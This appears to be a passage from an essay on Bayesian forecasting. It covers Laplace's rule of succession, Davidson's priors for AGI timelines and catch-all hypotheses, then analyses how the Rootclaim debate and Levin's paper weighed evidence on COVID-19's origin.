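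For a yes-or-no question, the forecaster uses the base rate as the prior and updates it with likelihood ratios for the details of the case, such as troops gathering before a possible invasion. She must not use the same feature twice. If her base rate comes only from crises in which troops gathered at the border, she can't also count the troops as new evidence.

Every case belongs to many classes, which can have very different base rates. A border crisis may be one of several hundred since 1945, one of a few dozen between neighbours with a recent war, and one of three under the present leader. Most cases in a broad class don't resemble the one at hand, while a narrow class has too few cases to give a reliable rate, and the narrowest contains only the present crisis. The rules of probability don't solve this reference class problem, but a forecaster can compare the base rates from several classes.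 The choice of class hardly matters if the rates are close, and otherwise their spread is a fair measure of how uncertain an estimate from past cases is.

### Laplace's rule

If an event has never happened in the period that seems relevant, a simple count gives it a base rate of zero. The usual remedy is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened in s out of n trials, the rule puts its chance in the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if the forecaster had seen one extra success and one extra failure. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, call the rule the oldest Bayesian account of generalising from repeated observations after Bayes's own.

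Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* explains the formula with billiard balls. Someone rolls a ball and marks where it stops, then rolls five more. Two stop to the left of the mark and three to the right. The next ball could take any of seven places in the left-to-right order of the six balls, all equally likely. Three of those places are to the left of the mark, so the chance that the ball stops there is 3/7, which is (2 + 1)/(5 + 2).

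After n years without an event, the rule puts the chance of another quiet year at (n + 1)/(n + 2). The chance that the following year is quiet too is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Multiplying the fractions for m years cancels nearly everything and leaves (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). Therefore:

chance of at least one event in the next m years = m/(n + m + 1)

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years, so the chance that somebody will in the next ten is 10/92, or 10.9%. The attack on Nagasaki doesn't count as a success in this calculation. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) explain in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* that a forecaster who starts counting from an event is certain to find that event in her data, so it gives no information about the rate.

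If she had counted in months, with 972 months without an attack and 120 months ahead, she would have got 11.0%. The choice of unit matters more when the record is short. In Sevilla and Erdil's example, two seismologists have watched a region for a decade without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of an earthquake in the next decade at 1/3. The other counts ten separate years and gets 10/21, or 48%. They disagree because each assumed a 50% chance of an earthquake in the first trial, whatever its length. For a record with no events, Sevilla and Erdil's corrected formula is t/(T + t), where T is the time observed and t is the time ahead. It gives the same answer in any unit, 50% for the earthquake and 11.0% for the nuclear attack.

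The start date has a much larger effect. A forecaster might argue that the end of the Cold War changed the risk so much that only the 35 years since 1991 are relevant. Her answer is then 10/46, or 21.7%, twice as high as before. Switching from years to months raises that figure by only half a percentage point. She may have chosen 1991 because she thought the world had become safer, yet her estimate has doubled. The 46 years she discarded were evidence that attacks are rare, and the rule gives a higher probability when the record without attacks is shorter. If she thinks the world is safer, she has to add that judgement separately.

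The choice of start date matters less when the record is longer and contains several events. In 2022, Sevilla and Erdil estimated the probability that Chile would have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. They got 52% using only the date of the most recent such earthquake, 62% using the latest three, and 56% using all fourteen since 1906. Forecasters have no such series for nuclear attacks, so they have to argue about the start date.

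### Davidson's forecast for advanced AI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, which funds research on the risks of AI, adapted Laplace's rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much labour and computing power the field was using and that it had not yet produced AGI.

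After 64 years of failure, from 1956 to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting from 1800 instead lowers this to 7%, and counting from 2000 raises it to 43%. Davidson rejected all these figures because the rule implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten, and ambitious projects rarely succeed so fast. He therefore replaced the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, 1/N. On his preferred settings, the chance of success in the next m years after n years of failure is then m/(N + n + m − 1), which is the same as Laplace's rule when N is 2.

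Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability was 1/300, which gives 4% by 2036. His preferred range ran from 1/1,000, which gives 1.5%, to 1/100, which gives 9%. He based it on four reference classes:

- Scientific fields have achieved many ambitious goals. His eleven examples took a median of 75 years, but the list leaves out the failures. It suggested 1/300 on a cautious reading and 1/50 on an optimistic one.
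- Technologies that transform work and society are rare, which suggested a ceiling of about 1/130.
- Researchers in 2020 were pursuing other transformative technologies too, and a high figure for all of them would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs.
- Mathematicians settle a notable open conjecture with a probability of about 1/170 a year. This class had the best data, but he considered it the least relevant.

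He described all the arguments as fairly weak. Reviewers proposed other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold.

He also counted trials by growth in research effort, which gave 8%, and by growth in computing power, which gave 15%. Both were rising fast, so he expected many trials before 2036. He then combined the three methods, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and got a final estimate of 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

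In comments on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post about his work, Davidson gave a further argument against Laplace's rule. Suppose someone in 1956 gives a 20% credence to AGI being impossible and 80% to Laplace's rule. The rule makes early success so likely that, after 64 years of failure, the credence in impossibility rises above 90%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is less than 2%. With a lower first-trial probability of 1/100, failure is less surprising, so the chance by 2036 is higher, at 6.3%. Davidson also conceded that his range might be too low because he chose it already knowing that nobody had built AGI.

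A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary of the report, called the framework useless because AGI has no clear "first trial", let alone one that reveals the odds of later trials. Davidson granted that research isn't a series of independent attempts. He compared his model with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades their results were within a factor of two of each other. A more serious problem is that he set several inputs by intuition. He also deliberately left out how capable AI systems already were, so the 8% is only a starting point. By 2026, most of the relevant evidence is of the kind he excluded.

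The report still shows that, within its framework, anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have expected, before research began, that it would take centuries. Decades of failure alone don't justify such a low probability.

Davidson's correction also makes the forecast of a nuclear attack less sensitive to the start date. If a forecaster thinks 1/50 would have been a sensible estimate for the first year, the chance of an attack in the next ten years is 7.1% counting from 1945 and 10.6% counting from 1991. Without the correction, the later start date doubled the estimate.

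### Something not on the list

A list of explanations is rarely complete, unlike the list of answers to a yes-or-no question about an event. A forecaster can add a catch-all hypothesis, "something not on this list", so that the explanations she has missed don't start with a probability of zero.

*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) uses the example of a food inspector to show the danger of leaving out a hypothesis. She assumes that 1% of dishes carry salmonella in a kitchen that takes precautions and 20% in one that doesn't. All five dishes she tests are positive. The chance of this is one in ten billion for the careful kitchen and about one in 3,000 for the careless one, so if she began with even odds, she should now favour carelessness by more than three million to one. Then she realises that her test strips might be contaminated, in which case all five tests would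 certainly be positive. If she considers contamination as likely beforehand as a careless kitchen, it is now 3,125 times as likely. Even if she considers it a hundred times less likely beforehand, it is now about 31 times as likely.

The three-million-to-one ratio was calculated correctly, but the two hypotheses it compared were both probably false. The inspector could have noticed a problem before she thought of the strips, because her results were very unlikely even under the better hypothesis.

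A catch-all would not have warned her automatically. Suppose she had given it 1% and divided the rest equally between the two kitchens. To update, she needs the probability of five positive tests given "something else". The catch-all rises to 98% if that probability is 1, but falls below 0.01% if it is one in a million. Contaminated strips would make five positives certain, and strips that never change colour would make them impossible. The catch-all includes both possibilities and countless others, and she can't average over explanations she hasn't thought of.

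The statisticians in the 1962 debate disagreed about how much this matters. Savage said that anyone can complete the list by adding "something else", which would normally have a very small probability. George Barnard replied that nobody knows the probability of heads given "something else". Dennis Lindley said that a posterior compares only the hypotheses suggested so far, and that he would add a brilliant new one when it arrived. He was happy to give the unknown ones a small probability, ε. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1. E. S. Pearson suggested that people know at the start that their probabilities are conditional, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it".

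*Bayesian Double Descent* (2025), which discusses Lindley's "art of extending the conversation", notes that adding a model doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. After adding a new hypothesis, the inspector can still say that a careless kitchen is three million times as likely as a careful one, but not that the kitchen is almost certainly careless, as she would have reported before.

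Philosophers have tried to make room in the method for theories that nobody has proposed yet. Abner Shimony suggested a catch-all hypothesis in 1970 but advised against giving it a numerical probability. John Earman described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each taking part of its probability and leaving those of the existing theories unchanged. He saw that later theories would then get smaller and smaller shares. If the catch-all starts at 10% and each new theory takes half of what remains, the first gets 5%, the second 2.5% and the fifth about 0.3%, although the fifth may be no worse than the first.

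Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by using a symbol for the catch-all's probability and never giving it a value. Most of the time, their reasoner works as if the list were complete and treats every result as conditional on that. When a new hypothesis appears, she takes its prior from the catch-all, computes how well it would have predicted the old evidence, and rescales the other probabilities. This also deals with a puzzle the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Evidence a Bayesian already knows has a probability of 1, so it can't raise the probability of any hypothesis, yet scientists often count old observations in favour of a new theory.

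*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that the scheme loses the usual guarantee that a Bayesian whose list contains the true hypothesis will eventually predict as well as that hypothesis does. People can keep inventing false hypotheses that fit the existing data perfectly, and each may become more probable than the true one. The paper's remedy is to give a new hypothesis no advantage for fitting data that were already in when someone proposed it, so that only its later predictions can raise its probability. The food inspector can easily test such a prediction by trying a strip on a clean plate.

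A forecaster who must act, such as a ship's insurer, has to assign the catch-all a number. Savage's assumption that this number is very small looks optimistic. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued from the history of science that researchers repeatedly failed to think of theories that fitted their evidence and were later accepted. He calls such theories "unconceived alternatives". A forecaster can estimate how often she misses the right explanation by checking her old lists of hypotheses. If it was missing from 3 of her last 20 lists, Laplace's rule puts the chance that it is missing from the next one at 4/22, or 18%. This gives her a prior for the catch-all, but she still can't calculate how new evidence should change it.

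### A list of everything

In theory, a reasoner could avoid a catch-all by listing every possible hypothesis at the start. In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out how this might be done with a list of every hypothesis that a computer program can express. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives each hypothesis H a prior of 2^−K(H), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the prior, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. The reasoner then updates by Bayes' rule and averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, weighted by their updated probabilities.

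The penalty for length offsets the advantage of explanations that people invent to fit the data. A commenter on *G.A. Barnard* imagines a coin landing HHTHTTTHHT and someone proposing that this exact sequence was destined to happen. The destiny hypothesis gives the sequence a probability of 1, while a fair coin gives it 1/1,024. But a program for the destiny hypothesis has to specify all ten results, which takes about ten bits, and the resulting lower prior cancels the advantage. A new theory gets the prior it would have had from the beginning, however late somebody thinks of it.

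Nobody can run this procedure. Finding the shortest program for a hypothesis means ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) shows that versions a computer could run lose the guarantee of eventually predicting well, which was the main attraction. A forecaster also doesn't know how many bits it takes to express "the general is bluffing", so she can take from the theory only the common preference for simple explanations.

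In *Against strong bayesianism*, Ngo compares Solomonoff's procedure to Blockhead, an imaginary machine that does nothing like thinking but converses perfectly because it has stored a sensible reply to every possible conversation.

### Models that are partly true

People can't list every possible hypothesis, so they have to come up with some. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo argues that this is most of the work of science, and that Bayes' rule is almost no help with it. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, each of which rules out half the possibilities, so 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion. Ngo says that if every physicist with a relevant PhD had contributed one bit towards uniting quantum mechanics with general relativity, they would have finished many times over. They struggle to construct a good theory at all, and evidence for choosing among finished theories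 doesn't solve that problem.

He also objects that Bayesians assign probabilities to claims that are either true or false, whereas good models are usually partly true. The Earth isn't exactly a sphere, so a strict Bayesian should give "the Earth is a sphere" a probability of about zero, but the spherical model is excellent for astronomy, though useless for finding a ski slope. Newton's physics is also false, but much closer to the truth than Aristotle's. *Is cosmology just a plausibility argument?* (2009) reaches a similar view from within science. It argues that because no investigator ever has a complete list of hypotheses, the probabilities an analysis produces reflect how useful each hypothesis is for describing the data, not whether it is true.

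Many readers thought Ngo had mistaken loose language for partial truth. John Wentworth, another AI researcher, said the useful question about Ngo's example of a shop "500 metres away" is how large the error is, which is measured in metres, not in degrees of truth. Another reader replaced "the Earth is a sphere" with claims that are simply true or false, such as whether every point on the surface lies within a given percentage of the average radius. Ngo answered that scientists with a spherical model and an ellipsoidal one mostly want to build a third that combines the advantages of both, rather than choose between them, and that a list of true-or-false claims doesn't do that for them.

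Ngo also gave an example of a claim that is hard to word precisely. A friend says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years, but it is unclear whether that includes a future in which people have engineered themselves into another species or uploaded their minds to computers. The friend never considered these cases, so there may be no fact about what he meant. Wentworth would assign probabilities to the possible meanings, even if no observation could ever settle which is right. Ngo later objected that vagueness doesn't follow the laws of probability. If "the Earth is a sphere" gets 80% because it is roughly right, then "every point on the surface is equally far from the centre" should get at least 80%, since it follows logically, yet it is plainly false. Wentworth could reply that the second claim follows only if the Earth is an exact sphere, and that nobody gave 80% to the Earth being an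 exact sphere.

This dispute matters less to forecasters than to scientists. A well-designed question about a nuclear attack has a yes-or-no answer even if every model of deterrence is only roughly right. A forecaster can use several models to reach a probability without believing that any of them is exactly true. But she then needs another way to interpret the weights she gives them. One reader pointed to a proposal that a model's weight should be the probability that it is the closest to the truth of those on the list. Ngo replied that the second-closest model might still be very bad. The closest one might be too, so she can't judge from the weights alone how far to trust the combined forecast.

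Commenters accepted more of Ngo's point about building models. Wentworth agreed that Bayesianism by itself offers little or no guidance on how to construct a model, but maintained that it doesn't hinder the work and provides a good language for describing the result. Another commenter, who at first defended ideal Bayesian agents against Ngo, later wrote that he had come to doubt that Bayesianism is a complete theory of intelligence. He still endorsed it wherever someone can write down a reasonable set of hypotheses that contains the truth.

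A forecaster who knows which claims matter also has to work out how they depend on each other. Three yes-or-no claims can combine in eight ways, so a full set of credences needs seven separate numbers, with the eighth fixed because they must add up to 1. Twenty claims need 1,048,575 numbers. Nobody can estimate that many, so she has to decide which claims affect which others and ignore the remaining connections. Those decisions are already a model of the situation, and she has to make them before she can use Bayes' rule.

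## Weighing the evidence: the dispute over the origin of COVID-19

A forecaster who treats related clues as independent will usually end up too confident. Suppose ten clues each favour one hypothesis over another by 2:1. If they are independent, she can multiply the ratios to get 2¹⁰, or 1,024:1. If they are really only three independent facts, each reported several times, the combined ratio is 2³, or 8:1. Starting from even odds, she would be 99.9% sure in the first case and 89% sure in the second.

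To estimate a likelihood ratio, she asks how often she would see the clue if each hypothesis were true. When she comes to another clue, she must also suppose that the earlier one has already turned up:

P(A and B, given H) = P(A, given H) × P(B, given H and A)

She can estimate the two clues separately only if, once she assumes H, seeing A makes B no more or less likely.

Rootclaim, a project that the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf has been developing since 2016, applies this procedure to disputed questions. *Practically-A-Book Review*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes its analysis of whether Vladimir Putin has cancer. Rootclaim started from the 14.3% of Russian men in their sixties who have cancer and lowered this figure for Putin's healthy habits and family history. Putin had not vanished from public view for long periods, which counted 4:1 against cancer, and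 had kept his hair, which counted 2:1 against. His face had swollen, which counted 6:1 in favour. Chemotherapy both keeps patients at home and makes their hair fall out, so a patient who stays in public view has probably kept his hair too. The first two clues together may therefore count little more than 4:1 against cancer, rather than the 8:1 that comes from multiplying their ratios.

### The Rootclaim debate

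Wilf, who sold a fraud-detection company to PayPal for $169 million in 2008, has a standing offer to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions. One is that the virus that causes COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. The rival hypothesis is that it passed naturally from animals to people, most likely at a market. The disease first appeared in December 2019 in the Chinese city of Wuhan, where the Wuhan Institute of Virology collected and modified bat coronaviruses. Many of the earliest known patients had worked at or visited the city's Huanan Seafood Market, which also sold live wild animals.

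Peter Miller, a programmer and mountaineer who had researched the question on his own, accepted the bet, although $100,000 was a large part of his wealth. He and Wilf agreed on two judges and paid each $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The judges were Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in mathematical virology. The three sessions covered the early cases, the virus's genes and how to combine the evidence. Each had long opening arguments followed by hours of questions. Yuri Deigin, a biotechnology entrepreneur, stood in for Wilf in the session on genes.

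Both judges decided in favour of Miller and a natural origin. Alexander, who held the stakes for a fee of $1,000, raised his probability of a natural origin from about 50% to 90%. These outcomes may partly reflect Miller's skill. Wilf himself told the judges that Miller probably knew the subject better than anyone in the world, and a verdict is weaker evidence about the virus's origin when one side is much better prepared.

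Alexander put everyone's figures into a common format, and the table below condenses the result. Each entry gives the odds of a laboratory leak relative to a natural origin, and the last row is the product of the rows above it.

| | Miller | Wilf | Stansifer (judge) | van Treuren (judge) | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds, including the location in Wuhan | 4.4:1 | 80:1 | 128:1 | 165:1 | 16:1 |
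| First known cases at the market | 1:4,000 | 1:2 | 1:2,000 | 1:1,000 | 1:500 |
| New furin cleavage site | 5:1 | 20:1 | 20:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 |
| Odd form of that site | 1:2,000 | 1:4 | 1:1 | 1:59 | 1:4 |
| No known parent virus at the institute | 1:1,000 | 1:2 | 1:2 | 1:100 | 1:2 |
| Everything else | 1:1.3 trillion | 5.3:1 | 1:830 | 5:1 | 1:3.4 |
| **Final odds** | 1:5 × 10²⁰ | 533:1 | 1:1,300 | 1:285 | 1:17 |

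The starting odds compare a lab leak with a natural origin for a pandemic in Wuhan. Wilf assumed that nature produces a coronavirus pandemic once every 20 years and that 1.5% of these pandemics start in Wuhan, which comes to 0.075% a year. He also assumed that if the institute was working on the virus, it had a 15% chance of leaking it, and that a leak had a 40% chance of causing a pandemic, which comes to 6%. Dividing 6% by 0.075% gives 80.

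The furin cleavage site is a short stretch of the virus's spike protein that a human enzyme can cut, which helps the virus infect the airways. None of the virus's known close relatives has one. In 2018, the Wuhan institute and American partners submitted a grant proposal called DEFUSE to collect bat coronaviruses and introduce cleavage sites into some of them, but the funder rejected it. Miller replied that the site in the COVID-19 virus is a clumsy one that no engineer had ever used, and that the institute's published lists contained no virus similar enough to have been the starting point for building the COVID-19 virus.

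Daniel Filan, another viewer, estimated odds of 1:25. The six totals span 23 orders of magnitude, mostly because of Miller's, which he didn't mean seriously. Alexander, Filan and the judges all favoured a natural origin, but even their totals differ by a factor of 77. For comparison, a factor of 16 turns an 80% probability into 20%.

### The first cases at the market

Miller's most important figure was 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the share of Wuhan residents who were vendors at the Huanan market. The first officially confirmed patient was one of these vendors, but Miller argued that a leak could have come to light anywhere in the city.

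This figure is the probability of the clue if there was a leak. The likelihood ratio also depends on the probability that a natural outbreak would have come to light at this particular market. The 4,000:1 in the table corresponds to setting that probability at 40%. Wilf put it below 3%, because in the SARS outbreak of 2002 the virus had mostly reached humans through restaurants and people who handled wild animals as food. He also thought that a leaked virus had at least a 1% chance of surfacing at the market, which had 10,000 visitors a day, poor ventilation and cold, wet surfaces. His estimates give a ratio of at most 3:1.

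A likelihood ratio compares the probability of the evidence under two hypotheses, and it is easy to mistake one of those probabilities for the ratio. Michael Worobey, a biologist whose maps of early cases are central to the argument for the market, told an interviewer that there was a 1 in 10,000 chance of the cases clustering there as they did if the virus had come from elsewhere. In *Three Bayesian estimates*, a post on his blog The Money Illusion, the economist Scott Sumner reports this as odds of 10,000 to 1 on a natural origin. To get those odds, Worobey would also have needed a prior and the probability of the cluster under a natural origin.

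The debaters used different reference classes to estimate how often a leak would first show up at a market. Wilf pointed to later outbreaks in Chinese cities that had eliminated the virus. About half began at markets, including one at Beijing's Xinfadi market, which sold no suspicious wildlife. Miller answered that imported frozen food had carried the virus into those markets, so they were poor models for a virus arriving from a laboratory. He added that cases at Huanan had doubled every three and a half days, as they did everywhere else, which is evidence against the market spreading disease unusually well. His reply weakens Wilf's comparison, but it doesn't justify 1 in 10,000, because that figure depends on assuming that vendors were no more likely than other residents to catch the virus early or to have doctors notice a cluster among them.

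The final odds depend heavily on this one ratio. If Alexander replaces his 1:500 with Wilf's 1:2 and changes nothing else, his odds go from 17:1 for a natural origin to 15:1 for a leak. The same substitution moves Van Treuren's odds to nearly 2:1 for a leak and lowers Stansifer's to 1.3:1 for a natural origin. If Wilf adopts Alexander's 1:500, his odds for a leak fall from 533:1 to about 2:1. In *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the physicist Michael Weissman similarly notes that Alexander's result rests on a combined factor of 5,000 from two clues about the market. The table is useful mainly because it shows that this question deserves the most attention from anyone trying to work out which side is right.

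### Multiplying twenty stages

Wilf mentioned odds of 700 million to 1 for a leak, to show what the calculation would give if nobody allowed for human error. Miller replied in kind with a slide that multiplied some twenty improbable steps on the way to a leak and gave odds of about 5 × 10²⁵ to 1 against. Alexander at first called the slide awful, but later apologised in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, explaining that Miller had been trolling.

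Although the slide is a joke, it shows what Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits it by breaking an event into many steps, giving each a lowish probability and multiplying, without considering how each step's probability changes once the earlier steps have happened. In Alexander's example, there was perhaps a 1 in 10 chance that engineers would choose the cleavage site's weak core, and a 1 in 20 chance that they would add an extra amino acid, proline, in front of it. Multiplying gives 1 in 200. But scientists who do one odd thing to a cleavage site may be testing odd cleavage sites. If half of those who chose the weak core would also have added the proline, the combined probability is 1 in 20.

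Deigin suggested that many such oddities might go together because the scientists wanted to learn how pandemic viruses arise in nature, and so deliberately made theirs look natural. The calculation can include this explanation at a low probability, even though it sounds like an excuse that could explain anything. Suppose that 2% of engineering projects would imitate nature closely enough to produce natural-looking features as often as evolution does. Then any set of such features is at least 2% as probable under engineering as under evolution, so together they can't count more than 50:1 against an engineered virus, however many there are. If Miller multiplied ten of them at 5:1 each, he would get almost ten million to one.

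A chain of twenty steps also describes only one route to the event. A reader of Alexander's blog pointed out that the institute could have released a natural virus it had collected, without engineering anything. Most of the steps on the slide would then be irrelevant.

### Cautious and uncautious factors

Wilf's main complaint about the verdict was that the judges had weighed his cautious factors against Miller's incautious ones. He said he could have claimed that the cleavage site had a one in a million chance of evolving naturally, but he used 1 in 20 to allow for the possibility that his analysis was wrong. Miller made no such allowance for the market. If both had made their boldest claims, the two clues together would have favoured a leak by 100:1. With only Wilf's claim discounted, they favoured a natural origin by 500:1. Both judges gave the cleavage site about the same weight as Wilf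 had, 20:1 and 25:1, as if he had conceded that it was worth no more.

This complaint about the arithmetic is fair, but Miller could make the same one about the table. Discounting is only fair if the same person applies the same standard to every factor. Wilf had asked Alexander to use the adjusted figures from Rootclaim's website, while Miller had never produced adjusted figures and didn't ask for changes. Alexander therefore printed Wilf's considered estimates next to figures Miller had offered as a joke, and he later wrote that this had been unfair to Miller.

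Wilf also observed that strong evidence should rarely point both ways. If a natural origin is true, the chance of finding evidence that favours a leak by 10,000:1 or more is at most 1 in 10,000, and the same holds in reverse. An analyst who assigns factors this large to both sides is more likely to have made a mistake than to have seen a rare coincidence. Alexander found that he had done this and lowered some of his figures.

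The judges denied that the calculation had decided the matter. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words on the evidence before adding any numbers, and doubted that a Bayesian calculation was an appropriate way to compare the hypotheses. He included one because he had criticised Rootclaim's at length and thought it fair to attempt his own. Van Treuren weighed the evidence both intuitively and by calculation, and was relieved when the results agreed. He wrote of such methods, "I think they maximize legibility, not objectivity". His reason was that the intuitive choices remain but are harder to see. His relief suggests that he would have looked for an error if the results had disagreed, so the calculation was hardly an independent check.

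Alexander told Wilf to train five people in the method, instead of holding more debates, and see whether they independently reached similar answers. Wilf doubted that this would persuade a wide audience. The exercise would be a good test of whether the method gives consistent results, though five people who had learned the same mistake would also agree with each other.

### Levin's four factors

Most of the numbers in the debate were personal judgements. Andrew Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, tried to derive them from data. Levin, an economist at Dartmouth College, multiplied four likelihood ratios in favour of a leak:

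- 2.3 because the pandemic began in China
- 20 because, within China, it began in Wuhan
- 27 for where and when people with no known link to the market fell ill
- 12 for where and when vendors inside the market fell ill

The product is 14,900:1 for a leak. Levin started from even odds, so this is also his final estimate, though he suggests some readers might prefer to start at 100:1 in either direction. Someone who started at 100:1 for a natural origin would end at 149:1 for a leak.

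Levin estimated each country's share of the risk of a laboratory leak by dividing its number of papers on bat coronaviruses by its income per person, which he used as a rough guide to laboratory safety. China's share was 43.6%. For a natural outbreak, he used China's share of the people who live within the range of bats that carry SARS-like viruses, which was 19.4%. The ratio of the two shares is 2.25, which rounds to the 2.3 he used. Without the adjustment for income, China's share of the papers is 30.1%, and the ratio drops to about 1.6.

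For the 20, he noted that about a fifth of the Chinese researchers who wrote such papers worked in Wuhan. He argued that no animal on sale there made a natural outbreak especially likely to start in that city, so he set the chance at Wuhan's share of China's population, around 1%. Multiplying by the 19.4% puts the chance that a natural pandemic would begin in Wuhan at about 0.2%. Wilf, who was also arguing for a leak, had used 1.5%, Wuhan's share of the urban population of East Asia. Miller had used 3%, and thought Wuhan's place in the wildlife trade might raise it to 10%. With Wilf's figure, Levin's two factors for location would be worth about 6:1 together instead of 46:1. This is the reference class problem again, and Levin's choice is at the extreme end.

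The 27 comes from a statistical model. Levin divided central Wuhan into squares of about one square kilometre and wrote two equations for the chance that a patient without a market link would fall ill in a given square in a given five-day period. The equation for a natural origin used population density and the distance to the nearest recent case with a market link. The equation for a leak used the same distance, but also gave the south-east bank of the Yangtze its own rate of cases. Several laboratories are on that bank, across the river from the market. The data were 27 times as probable under the equation for a leak.

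This shows that one equation fits better than another, but each equation is only one version of its hypothesis. A natural outbreak could also have produced a cluster across the river if an infected shopper lived there. Levin also describes the cases on the south-east bank as a striking pattern before he introduces the equations. If the map gave him the idea for the variable, he tested it on the same cases that suggested it. His results also depend heavily on which variables each equation includes. When he removed population density from the natural-origin equation, to test a claim by Worobey's team that density had played no role, the ratio rose from 27 to 560 million.

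Levin handled dependence between pieces of evidence more carefully than most people in the dispute, because he estimated each factor assuming the earlier facts were already known. But his factors of 27 and 12 both rely on the same official search for early patients. He estimated that about 7,500 people in Wuhan had caught the virus by the end of December 2019, and the search confirmed only 174 cases in and around the city. If the search missed people in some systematic way, both factors are wrong.

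He had presented preliminary results at a Hoover Institution (2024) workshop six months before the paper came out. Sumner reports that the odds were then 100 million to 1. The published figure is smaller by a factor of almost 7,000. A careful analyst may well revise a model before publication, but such a large change suggests that the model was far more uncertain than either figure conveyed.

### Hypotheses that contain several stories

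A colleague asked Andrew Gelman, a Columbia University statistician and author of widely used textbooks on Bayesian methods, whether a sensible person should now be convinced of a lab leak. He answered in *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis of the origins of covid?* that he didn't know. He thought the likelihoods were a bigger problem than the priors, because somebody has to choose what counts as data, and because "lab leak" and "wet-market leak" are composite hypotheses, each covering several different stories. He meant this as a comment on this kind of analysis in general, not on Levin's paper in particular, and he admitted that the biology had put him off examining the details.

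The probability of a clue under a composite hypothesis is an average over its versions, weighted by each version's probability. Alexander partly accounted for this by estimating that the Huanan market provided only a quarter of the opportunities for an animal virus to reach people in Wuhan. A cluster at the market was almost certain if the outbreak began there, but a coincidence if it began elsewhere in the city. He therefore divided Miller's 10,000 by four, then by five out of respect for Wilf's confidence, which gave his figure of 500.

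The weights change as evidence comes in. On Alexander's figures, before anyone knew about the market cases, a natural origin in Wuhan had a 25% chance of being at the market and a 75% chance of being elsewhere. If the cluster of cases at the market was certain under the market version and had a 1 in 10,000 chance under the others, the market version becomes more than 3,000 times as probable as all the others combined. Someone who has counted the cluster as strong evidence for a natural origin can't explain the lack of any infected animal from the market by saying that the virus may have jumped to humans elsewhere, because the cluster has nearly eliminated that version.

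Supporters of a leak can make the same mistake. They may explain the cleavage site by saying that scientists built the virus, and its clumsy design by saying that they only collected it. Either explanation might be true, but no single version of the leak can use both. Weissman, commenting on Gelman's post, agreed about composite hypotheses and said that his own analysis separates a market origin from other natural ones, and modified viruses from unmodified ones. He also pointed out that Levin had tested only the market version of a natural origin. Evidence against the market is therefore weaker evidence against natural origins in general than the 14,900:1 suggests.

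### How people chose the evidence

Gelman's other worry, the choice of data, is harder to fix because the data are often selected before an analyst sees them. The LessWrong post *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning, as applied to the origins of COVID-19* illustrates this with a pack of cards. Suppose 200 different patterns would catch someone's eye in a shuffled pack, and each has a 1% chance of appearing in a fair shuffle. A fair shuffle will contain two of them on average, so it would be a mistake to count one as 100:1 evidence of cheating, or two as 10,000:1.

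A virus and a city also have many features, and Alexander suggested that the location in Wuhan might deserve some discount for this reason, though he couldn't say how much. He thought the cleavage site deserved none, because people had suspected a leak before anyone noticed it. But the site is still subject to another kind of selection. It makes the virus much better at infecting people, and a bat virus without one might never have caused a pandemic. So an analyst has to estimate how often natural viruses *that start pandemics* have such a site, which is much more often than bat viruses in general do.

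Describing a clue in a particular way can also be a form of selecting evidence. In a discussion under Gelman's later post, *Controversy over different estimates of covid origins probabilities* (2025), one reader said that the Wuhan laboratory had planned to insert a furin site exactly where the virus has one. Another quoted the DEFUSE proposal, which described a plan to introduce "appropriate human specific cleavage sites" where there were mismatches, and noted that such a site can only work in one place on the spike. A plan to make this exact virus would be overwhelming evidence of a laboratory origin, but a plan to experiment with cleavage sites is much weaker evidence, because laboratories that study coronaviruses have good reasons to be interested in these sites.

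The most contested example is the list of early patients. If doctors had looked only for people with links to the market, every known case would have had one whichever hypothesis was true, so the ratio would be 1:1. George Gao, who headed China's disease control centre at the time, reportedly told the BBC that investigators may have focused too much on the market. Worobey replied that officials noticed the connection only on 30 December and added it to the diagnostic criteria on 3 January. In one group of hospitals, 10 of the 19 earliest patients had market links, and doctors could hardly have selected them for those links before anyone had noticed the connection.

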